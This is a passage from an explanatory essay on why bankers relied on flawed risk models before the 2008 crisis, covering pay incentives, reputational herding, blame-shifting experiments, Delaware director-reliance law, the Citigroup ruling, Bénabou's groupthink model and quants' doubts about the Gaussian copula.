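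Pay that resembles a loan to the bank seems to have had the opposite effect. Executives who are owed a pension or deferred salary may lose it if the bank fails, and gain nothing extra if the bank does very well. Van Bekkum (2013), in *Inside Debt and Bank Risk*, studied 319 American banks and found that those whose top executives had more of this kind of pay lost less market value between July 2007 and March 2009 and fell less on their worst days on the stock market. Banks with little of it had gained more before the crisis. This pattern is what the principal-agent account predicts, but Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú found no clear effect in their smaller sample, and cautious people may choose cautious banks with good pensions.

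### Shareholders may have wanted the risk

Shareholders can also gain from these risks, so executives who take them are not necessarily cheating their shareholders. If the bank in the insurance trade has only $100 million of capital, a payout costs shareholders that $100 million and somebody else has to find the rest. Shareholders lose an average of $0.8 million a year from the payout but collect a premium of $2 million, so they gain about $1.2 million a year from a trade that loses money overall. Creditors or taxpayers lose about $2.4 million a year.

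If this is what happened, a chief executive who held many shares was serving the shareholders well, at the expense of everyone else who would have to pay. Some evidence supports this. Van Bekkum cites research by Beltratti and Stulz, who found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú found no sign that weak governance explained their results. In one version of their analysis, firms with more large institutional shareholders were somewhat more likely to fail, though the result was only weakly significant.

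On the other hand, DeYoung and colleagues found that boards tried to restrain their executives. After 1999, banks with a lot of private mortgage securities tended to give their chief executives a lower vega, other things equal. Shareholders may have wanted more risk than creditors did, but far less than they got. They also couldn't have knowingly approved a tail risk that they couldn't see in the bank's reports.

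Causation may also run the other way, from a bank's risk to its executives' pay. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú point out that a risky bank may need to give its chief executive more freedom, and therefore more shares, to encourage good decisions. It may also attract people who don't mind risk. In either case the pay would result from the bank's strategy, and changing the pay might do little to reduce the risk.

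### An incentive is not evidence of knowledge

Prager raises a different objection, that similar pay was common throughout the industry but only some firms collapsed: Lehman failed, while Goldman Sachs survived. He concludes that bad incentives explain the behaviour of people lower down but not of chief executives, whose fates he attributes mostly to luck.

I think this objection is weaker than it looks. If every bank took the same gamble, some would still survive, so pay could explain why the whole industry took too much risk even if it couldn't explain which firms went under. But Prager is right that pay didn't settle how an executive would respond to a warning. In The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009), Goldman describes how its mortgage business lost a little money for ten days in a row in December 2006. The firm noticed because it compared its profits with its models every day.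 About fifteen senior traders and risk managers, who also had large bonuses at stake, spent three hours going through every position. They looked at VaR and the other models, but they also discussed how the market felt, and Goldman then cut its exposure.

The main limit of the pay account is that having a reason to ignore a flaw in a model doesn't show that anyone saw the flaw. DeYoung and colleagues come closest to showing that executives knew of a flaw, but they show only that executives thought some securities were riskier than others.

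Pay can make a bank reckless even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose fifty traders understand the risk in the insurance trade and refuse it, while fifty others think it is safe and take it. If each trader insures against a different event, about 47 of the fifty who took the trade will have a perfect record after seven years, with $14 million of extra profit each. The bank will probably promote them over the traders who refused. Its next executives will then trust the VaR figure, and years of profits and bonuses will have given them little reason to doubt it.

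## The view that models protected executives from blame

After a banking crisis in Germany in July 1931, the economist John Maynard Keynes tried to explain why banks around the world were in trouble. Banks lent against goods, shares and property, and protected themselves by lending less than the security was worth. By convention, a margin of 20 to 30% was considered adequate and 50% highly conservative. Shares had since fallen by 40 to 50% in most countries, and the margins had vanished. In *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values*, Keynes (1931) remarked that a "sound" banker is one who goes under "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", so that nobody can really blame him, rather than one who avoids danger.

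The case for strategic cover applies the same reasoning to a conventional risk model instead of a conventional margin. An executive who used the same kind of VaR model as every other large bank, with the regulator's approval, could cite both facts as an excuse if the model proved wrong. An executive who rejected the model and then made a mistake would not have that excuse.

Keynes didn't accuse bankers of calculating this. In the same essay he called them "by nature blind" and said they worked so hard at keeping up appearances that they stopped questioning their own position until it was too late. He thought the idea of a bankers' conspiracy was absurd. His remark describes who gets blamed after a crash and leaves open whether bankers had that in mind beforehand.

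### Why it costs less to be wrong together

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains when managers would copy others to avoid blame. In its model of "reputational herding", managers imitate each other's investments and ignore important private information. This is bad for society but can be rational for managers who worry about their reputations in the job market.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, restate the model simply. Two managers decide, one after the other, whether to make an investment that will either succeed or fail. Each manager is either "smart" or "dumb", and neither knows which. Each receives a private signal, good or bad, about the investment. A smart manager's signal contains some information, while a dumb manager's is noise. The managers ignore profit and care only about how likely the job market thinks they are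 to be smart, once everyone has seen both decisions and the result.

Suppose half of all managers are smart and the investment has a 50% chance of success. A smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time and a dumb manager's is right half the time. Scharfstein and Stein also assume that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes. As Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in *Reputational Herding*, they "observe a piece of the same truth", so a surprise that fools one will often fool another. Take the extreme case, in which two smart managers always receive the same signal. If the market assumes that each manager acted on his own signal, it will rate the second manager as follows.

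| Result of the second manager's decision | Probability that the second manager is smart |
|---|---|
| Right, and agreed with the first manager | 65% |
| Right, and disagreed | 53% |
| Wrong, and agreed | 46% |
| Wrong, and disagreed | 13% |

A shared mistake lowers the second manager's rating only slightly, from 50% to 46%, because the market can attribute it to bad luck that would have misled any smart manager. A mistake made alone lowers the rating much more, because two smart managers would never have disagreed.

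Suppose the first manager has invested but the second receives a bad signal. The two signals cancel out, so the second manager thinks the odds of success are even. Investing would bring the second manager an average rating of about 56%, and refusing would bring 33%. The market will eventually realise that the second manager copies the first whatever the signal, and will then learn nothing from the copying. But that leaves the rating at 50%, still better than 33%.

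The copying can be expensive. If the investment earns $100 million when it succeeds and loses $150 million when it fails, the second manager expects to lose $25 million but still invests.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding depended on smart managers making the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that it doesn't, except in special cases, such as when success and failure start out exactly equally likely. Suppose the managers' mistakes are unrelated, the investment starts with a 60% chance of success, and a failure costs $160 million. A good signal and a bad one cancel out, so the second manager still sees a 60% chance of success and expects investing to lose $4 million on average. Investing is still better for the manager's reputation, because the investment will probably succeed and make the manager look right.

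In this model, managers' reputations depend on how often they are right, not on how much they lose when they are wrong. Managers judged this way would be badly suited to controlling tail risk, because people who ignore it are seldom proved wrong. Real boards do notice the size of a loss, but only after it has happened.

Managers may also feel this pressure from shareholders. Brandenburger et al. show that managers who care about the current share price may make the choices the stock market favours, even when they have better information than the market.

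Going against the crowd has damaged some investors' careers. David Dreman, a respected contrarian fund manager, held on to financial stocks as they fell and lost his job, according to The Irish Times' *Stock markets, career risk and the safety of the herd*. The article also says that clients may leave a manager who refuses to join a bubble while it is still growing.

However, people can copy each other for honest reasons. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare reputational herding with statistical herding, in which investors use their own money and care only about profit. An investor who has watched several others buy may reasonably conclude that they know something, and buy too, even though the investor's own information is unfavorable. In some versions of the two models, the decisions are identical. A bank executive who adopted VaR because every other bank had done so may have wanted protection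 from blame if it failed, or may have thought that so many experts were unlikely to be wrong.

Charles Prince's most famous remark, often quoted as a confession of herding, has the same ambiguity. In July 2007 he told the Financial Times that as long as the music was playing, you had to get up and dance. He was talking about loans for corporate takeovers, not mortgage CDOs, and a bank that stops lending before its rivals do will lose customers and staff as well as prestige.

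### Records that an executive can defend

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made a related argument about whole organisations. In *Risky business*, written before the crisis, he described damage to reputation as a "dread factor" for senior managers. Almost anything can harm a reputation, so managers who try to control this risk end up trying to manage everything.

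Such managers face two risks in every decision. If they approve a loan to a property developer, for example, the bank may lose its money and they may have to explain themselves to an inquiry. A risk model can help them defend the decision even if it is useless for preventing the loss.

After the crash, Power's *The risk management of nothing* (2009) criticised enterprise risk management, the attempt to bring all of a firm's risks into one system. Power argued that it followed the "logic of the audit trail", producing records that someone could check but doing little to confront how firms depend on each other. He thought the security it offered was limited at best and illusory at worst.

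Suppose two risk officers review a large position in CDO tranches. The first writes that the position has a VaR of $90 million, below its limit of $100 million, and approves it. The second writes that the tranches might all fail together if house prices fell, but can't put a number on the risk. An auditor can check the first note in a minute but has nothing to check in the second. If the bank turns down the trade because of the second note and the market rises, the note documents an expensive mistake. A bank that rewards notes of the first kind will get more of them, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

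Power acknowledges in *Artefacts of risk management* that staff sometimes resist this pressure. Mikes found that risk experts sometimes tried to limit their responsibilities and sometimes tried to expand them, which someone who only wanted to avoid blame would be unlikely to do.

Banks also have good reasons to keep records. A bank with hundreds of thousands of employees can't run on hunches, and regulators need something they can inspect. Power's argument makes it plausible that banks valued models partly for the paperwork they generated, but it doesn't show how many executives cared more about the paperwork than about the risk.

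### Experiments on passing the blame

Some companies sell protection from blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, quote an advertisement from a firm that supplies temporary executives to troubled companies. The firm promises that the temporary executive can make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership starts with a clean reputation.

Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether people can avoid blame by passing a decision to someone else. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave player A a choice between two ways of dividing 20 points, each worth about $2.40. The fair division gave everyone 5 points. The unfair one gave 9 points each to A and player B and 1 point each to the other two players. A could also pass the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the other two players could pay 1 point to take away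 up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

In one version of the game, A could pass the choice to a die instead of to B. The die had a 40% chance of producing the unfair division. The table shows how many points A and B lost on average when the division was unfair.

| How the unfair division came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A passed the choice to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
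| A passed the choice to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Passing the choice to B cut A's punishment by about 70%, although everyone could see what A had done. Players who delegated could also expect to earn more, averaging 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

The researchers also ran the game without punishment to find out why people delegated. Only 17% of the A players delegated in that version, compared with 56% when punishment was possible. The two versions differed only in the threat of punishment, so avoiding blame was clearly a motive.

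When other groups played ten rounds, A's punishment after delegating stayed low even as the punishers gained experience. The share of A players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

The die is the closest thing in the experiment to a risk model, since nobody can fire or fine either of them. Players who used the die lost 2.98 points after an unfair result, compared with 4.64 for players in the same version who chose the unfair division themselves. The die therefore gave some cover, but much less than a person did. If the same is true in banks, an executive gets more protection from a respected risk officer who vouches for a model than from the model itself. A model does have one advantage over a die, which is that people expect it to be good at its job. (Later experiments have put AI systems in a similar role.)

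Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which delegation led to more selfish outcomes. The explanation was responsibility diffusion, in which the person who delegated felt less responsible and the person who took over felt that they were only carrying out orders. A bank can divide responsibility in the same way when traders stay within their limits and executives leave the limits to the risk department.

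These experiments show that people will hand a decision to someone else to escape blame, and that doing so often works. They are weaker evidence of how common this is in banks. The players were students choosing whether to take money from strangers, and the A players knew exactly what an unfair division would do. Most bank executives weren't choosing to cause a loss. The punishers also saw every move, while a bank's shareholders see very few.

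### Not knowing and following the rules

An executive can defend a bad decision by claiming not to have known about the danger (deniability), or by admitting to knowing the facts but claiming to have followed an accepted procedure (justification). These defences need opposite kinds of evidence. A signed risk report helps show that the executive followed the procedure, but it can ruin a claim of ignorance.

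People use deniability when they can get it. In an experiment by Andreoni and Bernheim, which Bartling and Fischbacher also describe, one player divided money with another, but chance sometimes imposed a bad result on the second player, who couldn't tell whether chance or the first player was to blame. First players tended to hide behind chance.

A risk model can support both defences at once. If a report puts the bank's total VaR below its limit, the executive who reads it has a reason to carry on as before. If the VaR figure misses a dangerous position, the executive can also truthfully say that nobody mentioned it. Prince used both defences in his evidence to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. He said that he hadn't known about the super-senior positions and that paper rated AAA wouldn't have caught his attention anyway, and both statements may well be true.

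### Directors who rely on experts

Citigroup, like many large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines when its directors must pay for their mistakes. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* protects them: directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on outside experts if the company chose the experts with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the experts' competence.

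This covers a good deal of what a bank's board does with a risk model. Directors who read a VaR report are relying on the risk officer who presents it, and the statute doesn't require them to understand the mathematics. (It refers to reports from people, so advice that comes straight from an AI system fits it less neatly.)

But the protection depends on good faith. A director who privately thinks the VaR figure is worthless can't rely on it in good faith, although the disbelief would be hard to prove. This gives directors a reason not to investigate a vague doubt about a model, because if they find a serious flaw, they can no longer use the model as a defence. If they don't investigate, they keep the defence unless a court decides that the failure to ask was itself in bad faith.

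The statute protects directors and members of board committees but doesn't mention officers, such as a chief risk officer who isn't on the board. Uebler (2010), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argues that it should also protect directors with a personal interest in the decision, if their reliance was reasonable and in good faith. The law firm Skadden (2014) warned after a Delaware ruling on the company Rural Metro that even conscientious directors had less protection than the words "fully protected" suggest.

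### The Citigroup ruling

Soon after the crash, Citigroup's shareholders sued current and former directors and officers, including Prince, on the company's behalf. They accused them of ignoring warnings about the bank's $55 billion of subprime exposure. The warnings included the bankruptcies of subprime lenders, the rating agencies' downgrades of mortgage bonds in July 2007, and a May 2005 column in which the economist Paul Krugman saw signs of a housing bubble.

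Chandler (2009) dismissed almost all of *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* before trial. The judge applied the business judgment rule, under which a court asks whether directors made a decision in good faith and by a rational process, not whether it was right. Chandler reasoned that a court looking back on a huge loss can hardly tell whether the directors misjudged the risk or judged it correctly and were unlucky.

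The shareholders also argued that the directors had failed to oversee the bank. To win, they had to show that the directors had set up no reporting system at all, or had knowingly ignored the one they had. Citigroup's board had an audit and risk committee that met eleven times in 2006 and twelve in 2007, and the shareholders accepted that the bank had risk controls. In Chandler's view, the public warnings were at most evidence of bad business decisions. Directors' oversight duties did not make them personally liable for "failure to predict the future". Chandler asked in a footnote why, if they did, directors should not also be liable for failing to make money from the crash.

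Reliance on experts played only a small part in the ruling. The ruling rested mainly on the business judgment rule and on a clause in Citigroup's charter, which protected directors from paying damages for mistakes unless they had been disloyal, acted in bad faith or knowingly broken the law. Chandler applied the statute on reliance only to the claim that the directors had misled shareholders. Even directors who were financial experts could rely in good faith on the staff who prepared the accounts.

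The ruling gave directors strong protection. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009), a commentary by a law firm that had represented the defendants, said directors now had, in theory, a duty to oversee business risk, but shareholders would find it extraordinarily difficult to win a claim based on it. The only claim the court did not dismiss concerned the board's approval of Prince's exit package, which Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009) put at $68 million.

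Under these rules, directors are safest when the bank has a working reporting system that doesn't show the danger, such as a VaR report that leaves out tail risk. If they have no system, a court may find that they neglected their duties. If they learn of the danger through the system and hide it from shareholders, they may be liable.

Following a procedure did not always protect executives. Two weeks before the Citigroup ruling, another judge on the same court allowed a case against AIG executives to continue because the shareholders had made detailed allegations of fraud by senior managers. And a court could protect executives only from lawsuits, not from losing their jobs. Prince had lost his job at Citigroup in November 2007, as the losses emerged, even though other banks had made the same mistake.

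### Britain's attempt to name the person responsible

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards complained that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. These two excuses correspond roughly to deniability and responsibility diffusion. That year Parliament passed a law that led to the Senior Managers Regime, which came into force for banks in March 2016.

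Under the regime, each senior manager must have the regulators' approval and a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulators can take action against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original plan would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped this before the regime began, so the regulators must prove that the manager did not take them. The 2013 law also made it a crime for a senior manager to cause a bank to fail through a reckless decision.

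This makes it much harder for a manager to say that the problem was somebody else's job, but it does less to stop managers from justifying their decisions with records. A manager who wants to prove that they took reasonable steps will want minutes, reports and the output of an approved model, so the regime may have increased demand for the kind of records that Power criticised. How much it protects the public depends on whether regulators accept a tidy file as proof or ask what the manager understood.

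### Whether protection was the motive

None of this proves that executives relied on models to protect themselves, because the models could have protected executives who used them for other reasons. The Citigroup ruling doesn't settle the question either, because Chandler dismissed the claims before a trial could examine what each director had believed.

Executives could have expected this protection, since the business judgment rule was well established long before 2007. But the rule protected almost any honest decision made through a sensible process. A board that had ignored VaR and relied on experienced lenders' judgment could have used the same defence. Directors therefore had little legal reason to prefer a model to other kinds of advice, which weakens the legal version of the cover argument.

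The argument is stronger for blame from regulators and damage to reputation. Regulators had built VaR into the capital rules, so an executive who used an approved model could defend that choice to them. Scharfstein and Stein's model explains why an executive would also want to use the same methods as other banks. Even so, the sceptics among the chief risk officers Mikes studied often overrode their models, and several still had a say in their banks' big decisions. If executives had needed to follow models to keep their jobs, these officers should have been at risk of losing theirs.

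Cover could still have mattered by making executives less curious. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 10% chance that the bank's model is badly wrong. Checking would take months and annoy the most profitable division, and if the model was wrong, the bank would have to give up profits that its rivals were still making. If the executive doesn't check, the model will satisfy the board and the regulator whether or not it is right. This can affect the decision even if the executive mostly trusts the model and never thinks about lawsuits. To measure the effect, you would have to remove the threat of blame and see whether the executive behaved differently, as Bartling and Fischbacher did with students, but nobody could run that experiment on the banks of 2006.

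## Self-serving belief and organisational routine

Two things besides honest trust and the wish for an excuse could explain why an executive never checks a risk model. The executive may not want to find a problem, and may come to believe sincerely that there isn't one. An economist has worked out this idea in a mathematical model of groupthink. Or the bank's daily work may depend on the risk model so heavily that even people who think it is bad go on using it. This explanation comes from two sociologists who interviewed the people who built and used the Gaussian copula.

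### Facing bad news or denying it

The psychologist Irving Janis coined the term "groupthink" in 1972 after studying disastrous government decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) asked when a group of rational people would ignore a warning they had all seen.

In his model, people care about the money they will eventually receive and about the feeling of looking forward to it, which economists call anticipatory utility. When bad news arrives, each person can accept it and act on it (realism) or discount, reinterpret or forget it (denial). Denial makes the wait more pleasant but leads to worse decisions.

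Suppose ten managers share the results of a bank's mortgage business, and each decides whether to keep buying mortgage securities. Each manager who keeps buying adds $100,000 to every manager's eventual wealth if the housing market is good, and subtracts $100,000 if it is bad. Buying takes effort that the manager values at $50,000. The managers start out 90% confident that the market is good, so buying is worthwhile. Looking forward to a dollar is worth 10 cents to them, and dreading the loss of a dollar is as bad for them as losing 10 cents.

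Then news arrives that the market is bad. A manager who accepts the news stops buying, while one who denies it goes back to being 90% confident and keeps buying. The table shows how the manager fares, counting money, effort, and hope or dread.

| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny the news |
|---|---|---|
| Manager faces the news | $0 | −$990,000 |
| Manager denies the news | −$61,000 | −$970,000 |

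If the colleagues stop buying, denial costs the manager $150,000 in losses and effort and brings only $89,000 worth of hope. If they keep buying, the manager will lose $900,000 regardless, and facing the news means dreading that loss, at a cost of another $90,000. Denial replaces the dread with $80,000 worth of hope, a gain of $170,000, which exceeds the $150,000 that denial costs.

The managers would all be much better off if everyone faced the news, but once they are all in denial, none gains by being the only realist. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

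Let H and L be what each manager receives if everyone buys in a good or a bad market, q the original probability of a good market, and α the share of a manager's result that depends on his or her own decision. Shared realism and shared denial can both last if

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − α)(−L)

and if people care about hope to a middling degree. In the example, the left side is $200,000 and the right side is $900,000. The value of looking forward to a dollar has to be between about 9 and 15 cents. Managers who cared less about hope would always face the news, and managers who cared more would always deny it.

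Denial spreads in this way only when it does harm. If the managers were making ordinary mortgage loans that stayed profitable in a mild recession, a colleague who ignored the recession and kept lending would make everyone a bit richer. The bad news would then be less painful and easier to face. Bénabou therefore expects groupthink mainly where the possible losses are very large and people can't easily leave.

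All ten managers saw the same news, so they aren't copying colleagues they think know more. They also don't care how they look to the job market, unlike the managers in models of reputational herding.

Bosses can spread denial more easily than their staff can. If a chief executive keeps buying bad securities, junior employees may lose their jobs, but a junior employee's mistakes do little harm to the chief executive. In Bénabou's model, staff therefore tend to adopt the boss's attitude to bad news but have little influence on it.

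Someone who does speak up may find that nobody wants to listen. If the bank has already bought the securities and can't sell them, a warning only takes away its employees' remaining hope. Bénabou shows that such a group would still benefit from protecting dissenters in advance. If people know that bad news will reach them anyway, they have less reason to deny it.

### How a sincere belief can follow pay

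A manager in denial isn't lying, because once the news has faded from memory, he or she really is 90% confident and would say so under oath. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, argue that people usually trade off accuracy against comfort without being aware of it, through what they pay attention to and remember. A manager might skip a worrying report or decide that its author is always gloomy.

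Pay can change the outcome of this trade-off. Suppose a new bonus scheme doubles what the managers gain in a good market. If all of a manager's colleagues have faced the news, hope is now worth $179,000 to that manager while denial still costs $150,000, so the manager will deny the news. The evidence about housing has not changed, and the manager has never consciously decided to ignore it because of the bonus.

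This differs from the pure bonus-seeking that Rajan and others describe, because the managers in the example bear the losses from their own mistake. Making bankers bear more of the losses should usually help, and in the example, tripling the possible losses would end the shared denial. But Bénabou finds that in some closely tied groups, a worse outcome can encourage denial because it makes the truth more frightening.

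Some experiments support the idea that money can affect sincere beliefs. Bénabou describes one in which Guy Mayraz assigned people to be buyers or sellers at some future price and paid them to predict it accurately. Their predictions still varied with whether they stood to gain from a high or a low price. Choi and Lou found similar evidence among mutual fund managers, who traded more actively after a year of beating the market but no less after a bad year. The increase suggests that they had become more confident.

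Bénabou's theory also suggests why risk models could matter. A falling market price is hard to deny, but many of the banks' assets had no such price. According to figures he cites, only 36% of Lehman Brothers' assets and 18% of Bear Stearns' traded in active markets with readily available prices in the second quarter of 2007. The banks valued most of the rest with models. If the people who chose a model's inputs were in denial, the reported values would stay high and seem to confirm that nothing was wrong.

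### Telling denial from honest error

Self-serving belief and honest error look much the same in the data. Either could explain why Lehman put the probability of a housing meltdown at 5%, and why, as Bénabou points out, employees of failing firms kept money in their employers' shares.

Bénabou and Tirole suggest three signs of motivated belief: the mistakes favour the person making them, intelligence and education don't prevent them, and people get angry when someone challenges the belief. Someone who was merely confused should welcome more information.

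In studies by the psychologist Dan Kahan and colleagues, the people who scored highest on tests of reasoning and numeracy made fewer self-serving mistakes than others on neutral questions but more on politically charged ones, such as gun control. If bankers are similar, a bank can't assume that hiring people with doctorates will protect it from wishful thinking.

None of these signs is conclusive for bankers before the crisis. Their mistakes did favour them, but many people with no bonus at stake made the same ones. Clever people can also make honest mistakes, especially if they all use the same data. Even an executive who knows that a strategy is risky may be furious with someone who points it out.

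The best test would compare people who had the same information but different amounts at stake. A clean comparison is hard to find because optimists may choose to work in the mortgage business. Bénabou mentions a rival theory by Eric Van den Steen in which bosses with strong views attract employees who already agree with them. A bank could then be full of optimists without anyone there having denied anything.

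Bénabou also extends the theory to regulators, whose careers would suffer in a crash, and to economists who had staked their reputations on free markets. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because it leaves few people whose optimism could serve as a neutral comparison. The model's two stable outcomes also make it harder to test, because if one bank ignores a warning and an almost identical bank acts on it, both results fit the theory.

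Bénabou's strongest evidence against mere pretence is that leaders have ignored private warnings. His examples include a vice-president's memo to Enron's chief executive, Ken Lay, and Edward Gramlich's warnings to Alan Greenspan at the Federal Reserve. A leader who only wanted to keep up appearances should still have wanted to hear the truth privately. But Lay and Greenspan could also have listened and honestly disagreed. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief at the level of a whole firm or market.

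### Private doubts about the copula

Many people who worked with the Gaussian copula openly disliked it, so they didn't need to deceive themselves about it. MacKenzie and Spears drew on 114 interviews with people involved in credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default), including 29 with quants. Only eight of the interviews with quants took place before the summer of 2007, but these are the most useful because the quants had no crash to explain away.

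Five of the eight gave an opinion of the copula, and MacKenzie and Spears report that four were critical. One critic had developed a rival model, and the other three had helped develop the copula and were still using it. The fifth, a junior quant at a hedge fund, praised its speed and flexibility but admitted that it made extreme events look too rare.

All five complained that they had to adjust the model to make it match market prices. A standard copula uses one correlation for the whole pool of loans, so the same figure should give the right price for every tranche, but it never did. A trader might have to enter 15% to match the price of a middle tranche and 40% to match the top one, even though both depended on the same loans. Traders called this the "correlation skew".

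Three of the five also said that the copula wasn't a proper pricing model. Quants who work on derivatives like to price a contract by finding a combination of simpler assets that will pay the same amount whatever happens. The contract should then cost the same as the combination, or someone could make a riskless profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other. The copula didn't price contracts this way. One quant called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation", meaning that it filled in the gaps between known prices.

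Five opinions are a small sample, and recent events may have influenced them. In May 2005, Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford to junk. The correlation skew steepened sharply, several hedge funds lost a lot of money, and on some days the standard copula couldn't reproduce market prices at all.

The quants' complaints were also mostly about pricing and hedging. Someone could agree with all of them and still expect the top tranche of a CDO to be perfectly safe. The interviews therefore show that users doubted the model, but not that they foresaw the crash.

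### Why the doubters kept using it

Until about 2005, quants had no alternative to the copula that they thought good enough for CDOs. Several then appeared, including one by the quant Martin Baxter, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank using Baxter's model, a fairly small participant in the market. The other banks kept the copula because much of their work relied on everyone using the same model.

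One reason was that traders needed a shared way to discuss prices. Two CDOs can differ in so many ways that their prices are hard to compare. Traders therefore ran the copula backwards to find the correlation that would produce a given price, and compared those correlations instead. They also used the correlations to negotiate. If two traders agreed on a correlation of 12% at the end of the day, they could adjust the price the next morning for any overnight change in the market. This worked only if both had similar models.

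The copula was never a perfect means of communication. Two versions of it could give slightly different prices for the same correlation, and the difference was enough to hold up a deal. By 2006 traders were giving up quoting correlations for the standard products and used them mainly for complicated deals. The copula's role in communication probably wouldn't have been enough to keep it in use.

Profit was a stronger reason. Suppose a bank sells a ten-year deal for $100 million and its model values what it has sold at $95 million. If the accountants allow the bank to book a day-one profit, all $5 million counts towards this year's results. Otherwise the bank books $500,000 a year for ten years. A trader who plans to leave after three years would get a bonus based on $5 million in the first case, but bonuses based on a total of $1.5 million in the second.

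Auditors became much stricter about day-one profits after the energy company Enron, which had booked them indiscriminately, went bankrupt in 2001 and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed the following year. Auditors now wanted valuations to rest on inputs observable in a market. This was a problem for CDOs, because nobody could observe the correlation between defaults. Banks had been using the correlation between companies' share prices instead, which was easy to criticise as a fudge.

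The banks responded by creating standardised CDO contracts in 2003 and 2004, partly to obtain credible market prices. A quant could put these prices into a copula model and run it backwards to get a correlation. In practice auditors accepted this correlation as "observed", even though nobody could get it without the model. They did so partly because the copula was the market's standard model. One interviewee said in May 2007 that when auditors came to look at the books, "we have to be market-standard".

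The auditors may also have wanted cover. After Andersen's collapse, an audit firm that approved an unusual model would have had a lot to explain if the profits proved false. In that case, traders would have had to use the standard model even if they weren't worried about blame themselves.

The bank also had to show that it had hedged the deal, so that later price changes wouldn't wipe out the profit. But the right size for a hedge depends on the model. Suppose a position needs $40 million of default protection according to the copula, but $60 million according to a better model. A trader who buys $60 million will seem to the risk controllers to be making an unapproved $20 million bet. If other banks keep pricing with the copula, the trader could also lose money for years before the better model proves right.

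A monthly service called Totem also let banks compare their prices with everyone else's. It sent trading desks a list of imaginary CDOs to price, then returned the anonymous prices from the other desks. A desk whose prices were too far from the average received nothing. Accountants and risk controllers used the results to check their traders, and the easiest way to pass was to use a copula with the usual inputs.

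In January 2007, a quant described the copula as mainly "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss). Without it, he said, the traders would leave for other banks.

A person can work this way without being confused or dishonest, just as someone can think English spelling is absurd and still use it because other people have to read what they write.

### J.P. Morgan follows the market

J.P. Morgan began using a model of its own invention for its valuations "because everyone else did", according to an interviewee. Running the early copulas backwards often gave two possible correlations for a middle tranche, or none. The bank's quants developed a method called "base correlation" that avoided this problem, and promoted it to the rest of the market. Other banks took it up in 2004 and 2005, but J.P. Morgan didn't use it for its own valuations until about a year later.

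The interviewee explained this behaviour, which looks like herding to avoid blame, by the bank's practical need to know the next day's prices. If most traders set their prices with base correlation, it will predict those prices well even if it is wrong about defaults. A trader could therefore trust the copula to forecast what another bank would pay for a CDO tomorrow, but not how many of the loans would default over ten years. Asking whether bankers "believed" the copula mixes up these two kinds of trust.

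The distinction matters most when a bank can't sell. A model that predicts other banks' prices is useful while they are still buying. If they stop, the bank has to hold the CDO and bear any losses on the loans.

Quants kept using the copula despite the crisis. In 2007 and 2008 it again failed to match the prices of the safest tranches, much more often than before. Before the crisis, quants had usually assumed that lenders would recover 40% of what a defaulting company owed. They changed the models so that recoveries would be lower in a bad economy. Replacing the copula would have meant retraining traders, accountants and risk controllers all at once.

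### Whether the doubts reached executives

We can learn little about the biggest losses from the quants' doubts. The derivatives departments where most of them worked lost money in the crisis, in some cases as much as a billion dollars, but not enough to destroy a large bank. The losses that were large enough came from CDOs built out of mortgage securities, which other departments often handled. Those departments relied heavily on the rating agencies' models. One firm that managed such CDOs had no correlation model of its own, and a senior figure there gave MacKenzie a blank stare when asked which one it had used.

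Some people in this business understood the agencies' models and took advantage of them. Two interviewees had used computer programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still earn a CDO a large AAA tranche. High yields usually mean that investors see more risk, so these two were probably not in denial about what they were buying, and their behaviour fits neither honest trust nor routine.

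The doubts may also never have reached chief executives. A quant who disliked the correlation skew had no obvious reason to tell the board, and a director who heard of it might not have seen why it mattered. Traders had even less reason to pass the complaint on, since their bonuses depended on the model. If Bénabou is right about hierarchies, a few realistic junior employees would have had little effect on an optimistic chief executive.

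An executive who tried to check the profits from CDOs on company debt could easily have mistaken three overlapping checks for independent ones. The accountants would have said that the valuations were in line with the market, the risk controllers would have said that the traders had hedged their positions, and Totem's results would have shown that other banks agreed on the prices. All three depended largely on the copula, so their agreement was weak evidence that the copula was right.

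## What bankers earned, sold and lost

Bank executives who expected a crash had good reasons to hide it, but they would also have wanted to sell their shares. Executives' trades are therefore better evidence of what they expected than anything they told investors at the time or an inquiry afterwards. Economists have searched the share dealings of bank insiders, and the property records of people who worked with mortgage securities, for signs that they sold before the crash, but disagree about what they found.

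### Shares that chief executives kept

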